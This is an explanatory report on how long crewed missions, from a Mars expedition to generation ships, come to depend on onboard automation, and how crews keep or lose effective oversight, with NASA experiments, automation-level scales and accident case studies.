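# How long crewed space missions come to depend on onboard AI, and how human oversight could be kept or restored

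## Long crewed missions and what it means to hand over control

A long crewed space mission is one on which people live aboard a spacecraft for years or, in designs for interstellar travel, for their whole lives. Software runs much of the spacecraft. It monitors the air, power supply and engines, and switches machinery on and off. This report calls that software, including any artificial intelligence (AI) in it, the *ship's system*. *Delegation* means letting the ship's system do or decide something that people used to do or decide. An *override* is a technical means for a person to cancel or replace the system's action. *Human oversight* is broader than an override. It is people's practical ability to understand what the system does, judge it, and change or stop it. Over a long enough voyage, the people aboard can lose most of their oversight even though they still have an override.

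### A Mars expedition and a generation ship

The nearer case is an expedition to Mars. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a review of ideas for crewed interstellar travel, describes a typical Mars mission as having a crew of three to six and lasting two to three years. Nobody has flown one, but it would follow the pattern of existing spaceflight, in which a single crew trains on Earth, goes out and comes home. Barring deaths, the people who understood the air system at launch would still be aboard at landing.

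A *generation ship* is a hypothetical crewed starship whose voyage outlasts its first crew, so their descendants complete it. Hein and colleagues sort the proposals into four classes by population and cruising speed, and count all four as generation ships.

| Class | Population | Cruising speed |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | under 1,000 | above 10% of the speed of light |
| Slow boat | under 1,000 | below 10% |
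| Colony ship | 1,000 to 100,000 | any |
| World ship | over 100,000 | below 10% |

Hein and colleagues admit that the borders between types of ship are fuzzy; world ships could just as well start at a million people. They regard trip time as the most important quantity. At 1% of the speed of light, a trip to a star four light years away takes four hundred years.

They also estimate when an economy could afford a world ship, the largest of the four. One estimate they draw on puts the price at about 10<sup>16</sup> dollars, a hundred times that of an uncrewed fusion-driven probe. Another assumes that the project takes 1% of world output and that output grows by 2% a year, which gives a date between 2500 and 3000. Faster growth brings the date forward, in the most favourable scenarios to just before 2300. They themselves conclude that development would probably start after 2300, by which time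 another way of reaching the stars may have made world ships obsolete. All of this is extrapolation over centuries, and it doesn't cover the price of the smaller classes.

Who is aboard matters more for control than how fast the ship travels. Hein and colleagues suggest thinking of families and communities instead of crews, because crews eventually go home. Most people on a generation ship would be born there and would hardly think of themselves as being on a mission. A space agency can select and train a Mars crew to supervise the ship's system, but the supervisors on a generation ship would have to come from whoever is born aboard.

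### One task at six levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the division of work between a person and a computer as a scale of ten levels, from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives a simplified version of the scale, which the table below applies to a single job in an imaginary cabin.

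The job is to keep carbon dioxide low. People breathe it out, and in a sealed cabin it builds up until it causes headaches, then confusion, and eventually unconsciousness. A scrubber removes it by blowing cabin air through a bed of absorbing material. Suppose the ship has two beds. When one fills up, a valve has to send the air through the other while the first regenerates.

| Level | Role of the computer | In the cabin |
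|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | A crew member reads the gauge, works out when the bed will be full and turns the valve. |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen recommends switching beds at 14:00. A crew member agrees or disagrees, and turns the valve. |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | A crew member presses "approve" and a motor turns the valve. |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The screen announces the switch. Ten minutes later the motor turns the valve unless someone has objected. |
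| 7 | Acts, then always informs | The valve turns and a message follows. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if its own rules call for it | The valve turns. The crew hears of it only if the software rates the event as important. |

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. Inagaki points out that the human remains the final authority up to level 5, because the system acts only with human approval. At level 6 the system acts unless someone objects, so a crew that is asleep or busy with a casualty consents without knowing it. Engineers sometimes want this feature because it keeps the air breathable when nobody is free to answer. Inagaki's example is a collision-avoidance system for combat aircraft. It warns the pilot to pull up, does not intervene if the pilot does so, and takes over the aircraft if the pilot does not respond.

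A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. In the cabin, collecting sensor readings might be highly automated and software might forecast the hours left in each bed, while the choice of when to switch stays at level 4. Inagaki reports that a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a similar arrangement for air traffic control, with high automation for gathering and analysing information and human controllers making most of the decisions.

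### Doing, deciding and changing the arrangement

The levels combine three separate questions: who performs a task, who decides what to do, and who may change those assignments. Saying that software "decides" means only that its output determines what happens next.

One party can easily decide on an action while another carries it out. At level 5, a person decides and the motor does the work. The reverse also occurs. Suppose the software displays an instruction to carry a fresh absorber canister to the scrubber, and the ship's rules oblige a crew member to comply. She does all the physical work, but the software has made the decision. Watching the crew work would therefore reveal very little about who was in charge of the ship. Collision-avoidance alerts on airliners come close to this, because the computer selects the manoeuvre ("climb") and the pilots fly it. But the pilots may disregard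 an alert if they are certain that it is wrong, so Inagaki places these alerts at level 4.

Changing who controls a function is a separate power, and airline pilots use it on every flight. They usually steer by hand at takeoff, give the vertical part of navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over the rest in the cruise, and take some of it back for the descent. Inagaki calls this *trading* control, and asks who should decide when a trade happens. The software could decide, using a rule that passes a function to the machine if a given event occurs. In favour of such a rule, he cites the engineer William Rouse, who observed that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for asking for it. But computers fail, and a crew that has to check whether the computer is taking over at the right moments has an extra job.

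On a ship, the right to change how much control the AI has matters more than any single handover of control. A crew may decide every valve movement for ten years and still have no right to change the rule that moves the scrubber to automation level 7 in an emergency. Another crew may leave the scrubber at level 9 but keep the right to return it to level 4 whenever it likes. The second crew has delegated more but given up less control, as long as it remains able to use that right.

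### What effective oversight requires

What "able to use that right" amounts to is the subject of a paper by a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

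- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and gives no such power.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, which risks exist, which interventions are available and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can settle on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can destroy this, and so can a watch so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders.
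- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three as the conditions of moral responsibility, so a person is effective if they are morally responsible and have the right intentions. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. To be called effective, a person must be effective enough for the job, but they don't specify how much is enough.

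The cabin example shows how a crew can have a working override while one condition for oversight is unmet. The scrubber runs at level 9. A red handle beside it disconnects the ship's system and lets a person turn the valve by hand. The crew tests the handle every week, and it works. Then one bed begins to lose capacity. The software compensates by switching beds more often, which its rules class as routine, and the panel light stays green. The officer on watch is rested and conscientious, and would act at once if she saw a reason to. She has causal power, self-control and fitting intentions, but she lacks epistemic access because nothing in front of her indicates that a risk is growing or that pulling the handle today would leave time for a repair.

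Weeks later the second bed weakens as well, and the alarm finally sounds. The handle still works, but she can now only use it to choose between two failing beds, so her causal power has shrunk too. If the gas has begun to cloud her thinking, her self-control is shrinking as well. A display of each bed's remaining capacity would have prevented all this without any change to the override, but only if the officer knew what the figures meant. People can lose that kind of skill on a long voyage because the machine does the work.

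An overseer's intention to step in can also weaken without anyone noticing. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must file a report after every override may hold back when they doubt they could justify it. They also warn of role conflicts. For example, an officer responsible for both the air and the power budget has a reason to leave alone a scrubber that uses a lot of power.

The four conditions come from argument, and Sterz and colleagues say that working out which design features help which condition will often need empirical research. A little evidence supports the conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing an AI system, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whether they could have prevented the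 crash. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the conditions to the design of the overseer's job, where a stimulating task and some autonomy should help to hold attention. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly.

Some critics doubt oversight altogether. People trust automated output too much in some settings and overrule correct output in others, and an engineer who automates a task because humans do it poorly often assigns the same humans to supervise the machine. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the research results mixed. The criticism does not refute their definition, which only states what an overseer would need, but it does mean that anyone who claims a particular crew meets those conditions has to prove it.

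### The kinds of evidence

Inagaki argues that qualitative discussion alone cannot settle who should hold authority over automation, and calls for experiments, simulations and mathematical models. Studying long missions also requires comparable cases and thought experiments.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a laboratory study of a dynamic control task, found that, perhaps surprisingly, operators had a better grasp of the situation and a lighter workload when automation selected among the options. Overall performance improved only slightly. When people and the computer generated the options jointly, performance was worse than when either did so alone. Experiments on letting people decide when to use automation have had mixed results. Inagaki cites one in which people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to switch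 automation on, and another in which tired people were less likely to switch it on when they should have.

The weakness of such studies is their laboratory setting. Automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague that the field should move away from constrained artificial tasks, and that existing models of levels of automation may be poor at predicting what operators do in complex real systems. Laboratory results are good evidence that an effect exists but weaker evidence of its size on a ship, and no experiment has lasted a generation.

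Comparable real-world cases are more realistic than laboratory studies. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded at once to a terrain warning but left the speed brake extended. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have saved the aircraft. That is a strong reason to consider high levels of automation for some actions, though one crash cannot show how often automatic retraction would do harm. The less a case resembles spaceflight, the more the comparison needs defending. Hein and colleagues model shipboard communities on early farming villages, whose estimated populations averaged about 1,100. Those villages show that small communities can last, but they did not have to maintain technology such as a fusion drive.

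The models described here are more useful for showing which assumptions drive an answer than for the answer itself. Estimates of the founding population that a generation ship needs range from 80 to 150 people, in a model by the anthropologist John Moore, up to 44,000. The length of the voyage does not explain the difference, since one later model finds 98 people enough for more than 6,000 years, while the figure of 44,000 is for a voyage of about two centuries. The model that gives 98 adjusts the rules on having children as the voyage proceeds and leaves out mutation and genetic drift; its developers call the result a lower limit. The estimate of 44,000 allows for drift and for a catastrophe on the way. The choice of what to measure can matter as much as these assumptions. Inagaki and two co-authors simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant and found that automation level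 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 was best for the operators' mental workload.

A thought experiment can expose a gap in a plan, as the red handle does, or isolate one question, as the off-switch game does with a machine's reasons for letting a person turn it off. It cannot show how likely the imagined events are. Claims about a Mars expedition can draw on measurements from real crews in orbit, but claims about a generation ship rest only on comparisons, calculations and thought experiments. Each claim about a generation ship deserves no more confidence than the weakest of those it relies on.

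## Why distance and repair work push control to onboard systems

People on Earth can do most of the work of running the International Space Station (ISS) because radio signals reach it almost instantly and cargo ships bring spare parts. A crew bound for Mars has neither advantage. That work then has to be done aboard, and a crew of four is too small to do all of it unaided.

### How long a message takes

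Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so a better transmitter cannot shorten the delay. The signal times for the Moon and Mars in this table come from *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by a NASA team (Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues). Those for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, follow from its distance.

| Destination | Distance | One-way signal | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
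| Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars, nearest | 54.5 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars, farthest | 401 million km | 22 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |

These times are minimums, because relays and ground equipment add further delay. NASA researchers expect a question and answer between Earth and a lunar crew to take 5 to 14 seconds. For a starship, the delay would keep growing as it traveled away from Earth. If the ship traveled at 1% of the speed of light, ignoring the time it spends accelerating, the delay would exceed the longest Mars delay after about 37 hours. After a year, each message home would take more than three and a half days.

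How much a delay matters depends on the work. ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* (2020) says even the lunar delay makes continuous control from Earth difficult or impossible. Delay interferes less with giving advice. In a study cited by Frank and colleagues, an expert guided people with no ultrasound training through scans, and they still got good images with delays of up to five seconds. Delay slows troubleshooting badly because each question depends on the previous answer. If engineers need ten rounds of questions to find a fault, signal travel alone takes 26 seconds at the Moon, more than seven hours when Mars is farthest away, and 85 years at Proxima Centauri.

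### What mission control does for a station crew

Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, divide the response to a fault into detecting it, diagnosing it, choosing a remedy and applying it. On the ISS, people on the ground lead nearly all of this.

If a carbon dioxide scrubber on the station began to lose capacity, someone on Earth would probably notice first. More than 80 specialists, with over 600 years of combined experience, monitor the station's data from the ground, some of them overnight. The crew typically cannot see that data because nobody expects them to monitor it.

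Engineers then propose causes and test them one after another. They ask an astronaut to check some things by hand and run other tests by sending commands to the station themselves, sometimes without the crew knowing. Once they have a diagnosis, a large team lists the possible remedies and compares their risks, costs and demands on the crew's time. If the repair uses up a spare part, the team can send another. If the fault is depleting a supply such as oxygen, a delivery gives the team more time to think.

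The crew usually makes the repair, while controllers follow it live and often read out the steps. Astronauts commonly stop and wait for an answer from the ground before going on. *Human Factors Experiment Design Process in the Context of Deep Space Habitat* (Ulusoy, Reisman and Kaufman, 2024) describes the same division, with astronauts doing the physical work and controllers helping in real time.

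Buckland and colleagues expect the arrangement to break down in stages. At the Moon, most monitoring can stay on Earth, but controllers may hesitate to command a vehicle whose present state they cannot see. On the way to Mars, the crew and the onboard software will have to do nearly all the monitoring for critical faults, and the crew may have to complete a diagnosis without help from the ground.

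### NASA's analysis of a crew on its own

NASA tracks about 30 risks to people in space, most of which concern harm to the body or mind. Buckland and colleagues analyse a different kind of risk, which is essentially that "the crew will not be able to keep the vehicle alive". NASA calls it the Human-Systems Integration Architecture risk. The "architecture" is everything that must work together to keep a mission going, including the crew, the spacecraft, the experts on the ground, and the data and communication links between them.

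To estimate how often a crew would face such a fault, NASA's analysts reviewed records of past missions. Over the station's lifetime, serious anomalies that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control occurred 1.7 times a year on average, with three to four a year in its early years. On ten of the eleven crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on experts on Earth during a significant anomaly. The Apollo mission reports list 362 anomalies, and about 35 problems needed urgent diagnosis.

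If faults occurred independently at the station's average rate of 1.7 a year, a Mars crew would face three or four on a two-year voyage and about five on a three-year voyage. The chance of having no faults would be about 3% over two years and under 1% over three.

The station is an imperfect guide to these odds. A Mars ship would be smaller and have less to go wrong, but it would also be new, so the station's higher early rate might be the better estimate. The count also shows how often crews got urgent help, not how often they would have failed without it. To estimate that, NASA's analysts reconstructed the timelines of past station faults and worked out how each would have gone on the way to Mars. On this basis NASA rates the risk as high for Mars missions and for lunar missions of more than 30 days. Although the frequency of faults is measured, the prediction that a crew would cope badly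 on its own is an extrapolation.

Buckland and colleagues suggest that AI could help a small crew watch the data that 80 people watch now. They expect people to keep diagnosing urgent faults because they believe AI will not replace human creativity and problem-solving, an opinion from 2022 that they did not test. Even if people do the diagnosing, the crew would rely on software to tell them that something was wrong. NASA (2023) similarly says that as crews become more independent of mission control, they become more dependent on their vehicle.

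Control has to leave Earth because of the distance, and so much of it would go to software because the crew is small. A generation ship might handle this better than a Mars ship. Keeping 80 mission control seats occupied day and night takes about 340 people working 40 hours a week. A ship of 10,000 could spare that many, provided it could keep training them.

### Imposing delays on a crew

In May and June 2012, Frank and colleagues tested how crews and controllers cope with communication delays, using the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a spacecraft's living and working area at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Each of the four crews had a commander who had flown in space and three experienced trainers or flight controllers, with eight more controllers supporting them from another building.

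The crews worked through two hours of an ordinary day on the way home from an asteroid. Their twelve jobs included filling a water tank for the plants, cleaning an exercise machine and using an outside camera to look for meteor damage. Some runs had no problems, while in others a valve stuck open after half an hour and a power converter shut off 45 minutes later. Other runs included a medical emergency, in which a crew member acted out the symptoms of a urinary problem.

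The study mainly compared one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds. The team also tested shorter delays but left them out of the analysis because the amount of training crews received had varied with the delay. Even 300 seconds is less than a quarter of the longest one-way delay to Mars.

Each crew first worked with tools like those on the ISS: voice calls, procedures in PDF files, and alarms that went off when a reading left its permitted range. Later it met the same delays and types of scenario with new tools:

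- Text messages, which people could reread when they had time.
- Electronic procedures that marked the current step and showed the controllers how far the crew had got.
- A diagnostic program that traced a fault to its likely source and recommended a procedure.

Frank and colleagues asked the crews to rate their workload from 1 to 10, where 3 or below is satisfactory. The average rose from 3.25 at the shorter delay to 4.1 at the longer one with the old tools, but did not rise with the new ones. Crews and controllers both found coordination harder at the longer delay. With the new tools, they found it easier and spent less time communicating, even counting text messages.

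The new tools helped the controllers less. Their workload still rose with the delay, and some said they now had more windows to watch. Surprisingly, neither the delay nor the tools had much effect on how much work got done. Crews finished about one job fewer with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay.

One crew member's comment shows how a decision can shift from mission control to the spacecraft without anyone reassigning it. The diagnostic program told the crew member which procedure to use, and mission control's agreement arrived after the procedure was finished. Mission control still had a say on paper, but the delay made its approval too late to matter. The program only made recommendations, which is level 4 on the automation scale, so the crew member could have refused, but had no other opinion to go on at the time.

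The experiment is good evidence that delay makes teamwork harder, but weaker evidence that the new tools help, because every crew used the old ones first and had more practice by the time it got the new ones. The crews also got all the new tools at once, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings how much each one helped. The experiment took place over only two hours, in a building in Houston, with no real danger.

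### Letting a station crew run two systems

The project then moved to a real spacecraft. *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, by Frank, Iverson and colleagues, describes how the project gave astronauts responsibility for two systems that ground teams normally manage. One was a machine that measures organic carbon in the drinking water as a proxy for its quality. The other was a set of 23 laptops that the crew used for schedules, procedures, email and entertainment.

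New software checked the results of each water test, looked for signs that the analyser was failing, and suggested what to do next. It also recommended when to schedule tests and maintenance. The crew could reject its recommendations or add their own tasks. They were asked to look for answers in diagrams, reference pages and short training videos before calling the ground.

The experiment ran for seven months, and crews managed the two systems on 22 occasions. Frank and colleagues had reliable answers to check against only for the water analyser, where the crew and software together had a success rate of 88%, so roughly one result in eight was wrong. That may be tolerable for a water analyser when mission control can catch the mistakes, but it would be harder to accept for an air supply on the way to Mars.

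The crew also depended on Earth to define what counted as a normal water result. The software classified a result as abnormal if it fell outside a set range, which engineers and flight controllers on the ground adjusted from time to time. The crew made the routine decisions using that range. A ship far from Earth would need someone aboard who could also adjust it.

### What is automated aboard crewed craft in late 2026

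Much of the automation that flies with crews today is conventional software. SpaceX's Dragon capsule docks with the ISS by itself while the astronauts watch, ready to take over. When a Soyuz rocket failed in October 2018, its escape system automatically pulled the two crew members clear. On the station, NASA has demonstrated software that can power up and configure an equipment rack without support from the ground.

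Conversational assistants have also reached orbit. CIMON, a floating robot, first flew to the ISS in 2018 but relied on computers on Earth to hold a conversation. In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta announced that a version of Meta's Llama language model was running aboard the station, so that astronauts could search technical documents without a link to the ground. China introduced an assistant, Wukong AI, on its Tiangong station the same year. Google and NASA have developed a medical assistant to help a crew diagnose and treat illness when no doctor on Earth can answer in time, and have tried it on simulated cases on the ground.

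These assistants provide information and advice but do not operate the vehicle's controls. Astronauts may prefer this. None of the 25 respondents to a survey in Anderson's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026) wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously.

NASA had planned to go further with Gateway, a small station in orbit around the Moon. Up to four astronauts would have lived there for a few months of the year. While empty, the station would have had to run itself for up to 21 days without help from the ground. According to The Register's *2001 fiction set to be science fact?*, NASA planned for onboard AI to help crews work independently, manage the vehicle's systems and control robots. Software would also have detected faults and possibly repaired them.

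That test no longer has a date, because on 24 March 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced an indefinite pause to Gateway so the agency could concentrate on a base on the lunar surface, as The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports. Contractors had already built much of the station, according to DW (2026). Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) describes plans to reuse technology from Gateway's living quarters, including systems for autonomous operation, in demonstrations on the Moon. But a surface demonstration would be a different test from operating a crewed station that looks after itself between visits.

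### How much repair a starship would need

ISS crews often replace a whole unit when one component fails, but a ship bound for Mars with few spares cannot keep doing that. Buckland and colleagues say its crew would have to repair the units instead. Repairs take more skill and more time, and both are scarce in a crew of four.

On a voyage lasting centuries, the number of failures becomes a problem. Hein and colleagues report results from a reliability model they published in 2012. In the model, a world ship is reasonably reliable only if failed components are continually replaced with spares or repaired parts. A reliability of 99.99% requires three replacements a second, while 85% requires one every 20 seconds. The "several per second" in their summary is therefore the top of the range. They conclude that a crew could not detect and repair failures at these rates, and that the ship would need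 an automated maintenance system with advanced AI.

An illustration shows what such a rate would mean in labour. Assume a ship with a billion parts that last ten years on average, and assume that the crew replaces each one as it fails. Once the ages of the parts are well mixed, a tenth of them fail every year, which is about 3.2 per second. If each repair takes one person an hour, the number of people at work at any moment is

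people at work = number of parts × hours per repair ÷ average life in hours

Ten years is about 87,700 hours, so the repairs would need about 11,400 people working at all times. If each worked a 40-hour week, the ship would need about 48,000 repair workers.

The billion parts are an assumption, not a figure from a ship design. A smaller ship, such as the Chrysalis generation-ship design for at most about 2,400 people, would have fewer parts. The table varies the assumptions but keeps the repair time at one hour.

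| Parts | Average life | Failures | At work at any moment | Workers on a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 years | 3.2 per second | 11,400 | 48,000 |
| 1 billion | 100 years | one every 3 seconds | 1,140 | 4,800 |
| 100 million | 10 years | one every 3 seconds | 1,140 | 4,800 |
| 10 million | 10 years | one every 32 seconds | 114 | 480 |
| 1 million | 10 years | one every 5 minutes | 11 | 48 |

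### Does the repair rate make AI necessary?

People could probably do the repairs at the low end of Hein and colleagues' range, which is one replacement every 20 seconds. If each replacement takes an hour, this needs about 760 full-time workers, less than 1% of a world ship's population of 100,000. But the low end comes with a lower reliability of 85%. If reliability has its usual engineering meaning, the probability that a system keeps working for the whole mission, about one ship in seven would fail.

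At the top of the range, 48,000 repair workers would be about half of everyone aboard a ship of 100,000 people, including children. The dry and wet world ships, two of the designs that Hein and colleagues review, would each carry 250,000 people, and the same workforce would be about a fifth of them. A society could perhaps live like that, though it would have little labour to spare for anything else. These figures also leave out finding the failures. Inspecting each of a billion parts for one minute a year would occupy another 1,900 people at any moment.

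A larger crew helps only if the number of parts grows more slowly than the number of people. More people need more living space, air and water, and so more machinery. In the illustration, a ship of 100,000 people has 10,000 parts per person. Doubling both the crew and the parts would leave the same share of people doing repairs, about 48%. Cutting parts to 1,000 per person would lower that share to about 5%.

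Besides using AI, designers can therefore choose simpler machines, make parts last longer, or put them where people can reach and swap them quickly. Hein and colleagues themselves call for modular, accessible components, and suggest that engineered biological parts might one day heal themselves. A designer who wanted to keep people in charge might accept a heavier or less efficient machine because a person could repair it in ten minutes.

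Even if robots do most of the repairs, people can still make the decisions, just as controllers on Earth now direct repairs that astronauts carry out. At 3.2 failures a second and one minute per approval, about 190 people working at any moment could approve every repair. But hardly anyone could think carefully about hundreds of nearly identical requests in a shift. It would make more sense to let the robots replace worn bearings and filters without approval, but require a person's approval before they shut down a reactor or open an air duct.

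Repair decisions are difficult when one repair rules out another. If two pumps fail and there is one spare, where it goes may determine which part of the ship gets cooling water. A maintenance program that ranks jobs by urgency will make that choice automatically unless its designers have required it to stop and ask a person.

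## How operators lose the ability to take over

A crew can take over a pump or scrubber from the ship's system only if someone aboard can still run it. People who were once very good at a job can lose the skill within a single career, often partly because of automation.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains how operators lose the ability to take over, using industrial process plants as its main example. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still have to do whatever the designer could not automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails. Watching and taking over require abilities that people keep by running the plant themselves, which these operators now do less.

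An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a novice. If the readings swing after she takes over, she can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or she is misjudging her corrections. She has usually taken over because something is wrong, so the job demands more skill than normal operation does.

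Operators also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge argues that operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Following a computer's advice is no better, since the operator gets no practice in working out what to do. Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their manual skills.

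The final irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people so rarely have to step in. A crew whose scrubber has run perfectly for nine years has had almost no practice at stepping in, unlike operators who deal with alarms all day.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It also covers several losses, which experiments and accidents help distinguish.

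### Attention, awareness and skill

An operator may fail to take over because she does not notice the fault, does not understand the state of the system, or can no longer do the work. The table illustrates each reason with the imaginary cabin scrubber.

| Loss | What happens at the scrubber | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Carbon dioxide creeps up and the officer does not notice. | An alarm |
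| Awareness of the system's state | She hears the alarm but does not know which bed is in use or how long it has been failing. | Time to catch up, or a display of recent events |
| Skill | She knows the state of both beds but chooses the wrong repair or does it badly. | Practice, which she needed before the emergency |

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the scrubber's software did when it switched beds more often.

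Operators who run a process by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing and will do next. Bainbridge notes that they may arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have time to do this. Engineers call an operator *out of the loop* if she no longer follows what the automation is doing and so takes over slowly or badly.

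In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. When the program failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on their level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they were passively receiving information instead of working out the situation for themselves. A laboratory task leaves little time for established skills to decay, so the result suggests that losing awareness can be enough to slow a takeover.

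More automation does not always mean less awareness, however, as the later experiment *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* showed.

An operator who is paying attention can still misunderstand which setting is active. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. A possible cause, according to slides by SA Technologies, is that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

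### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS satellite receiver to correct for wind and current. A separate Loran-C receiver calculated the ship's position from the signals of radio stations on land. The navigator compared the two positions at about 12:30, and they agreed to within about a mile.

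The NTSB later found that the cable from the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed. It chirped for one second and showed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a display three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for that mark. The autopilot's manufacturer had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank fields or otherwise make the loss obvious. The receiver had a switch for a separate external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

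As a safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the comparison could no longer reveal drift. Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for more than 33 hours while the displays showed it on course.

Earlier GPS failures had been much easier to notice. The officers had seen the signal drop out for a few minutes at a time, which made the radar map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. They knew what the two codes meant, but all the watch officers testified they had not seen either code on this voyage.

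On the evening of 10 June, the officers had several chances to discover the error.

| Time | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare prevented him from seeing it. | He took it for the buoy and told the master that the ship had passed it. |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket have red lights that ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see. | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing more. |
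| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, intending to warn it that it was in an unusual place. | The call did not sound urgent, and the ship kept going. |
| 21:45 | The second officer had not seen the next buoy. | He told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing more. |

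At about 22:20 the ship veered suddenly and heeled over. The second officer switched to manual steering at once. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard right turn, but the ship ran aground at 22:25, before the helmsman could respond. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

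A shallow-water alarm should have sounded during the last hour. Officers normally set it to go off when there was less than three metres of water beneath the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, the setting used in harbour.

The officers had stopped checking the automation against independent evidence. The hourly positions on the chart and the ship's position on the radar map both came from the GPS, so both checks shared the autopilot's error. Loss of skill explains little of what went wrong, since the master had been at sea for 32 years and none of the four bridge officers had previously served on a ship with such an integrated system. The officers also had a working override, and the second officer used it as soon as he knew he needed to.

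The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. That is hard to reconcile with the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered after the grounding.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It also blamed their training, the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, with no simulator sessions or exam. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the oversight as the next step.

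The accident shows that several displays can agree because they all rely on the same faulty source. A crew in deep space would have no buoys or lookouts to check the displays against.

### Which flying skills last

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied what years of automation do to established skills. Sixteen working airline pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator over about five hours with different combinations of automation switched on. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

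All the pilots had learned to fly by hand in their first training, but only two said they still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) off. Even so, their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact. On the arrival part of the flight, they missed five of 48 altitude assignments without these aids and one of 48 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

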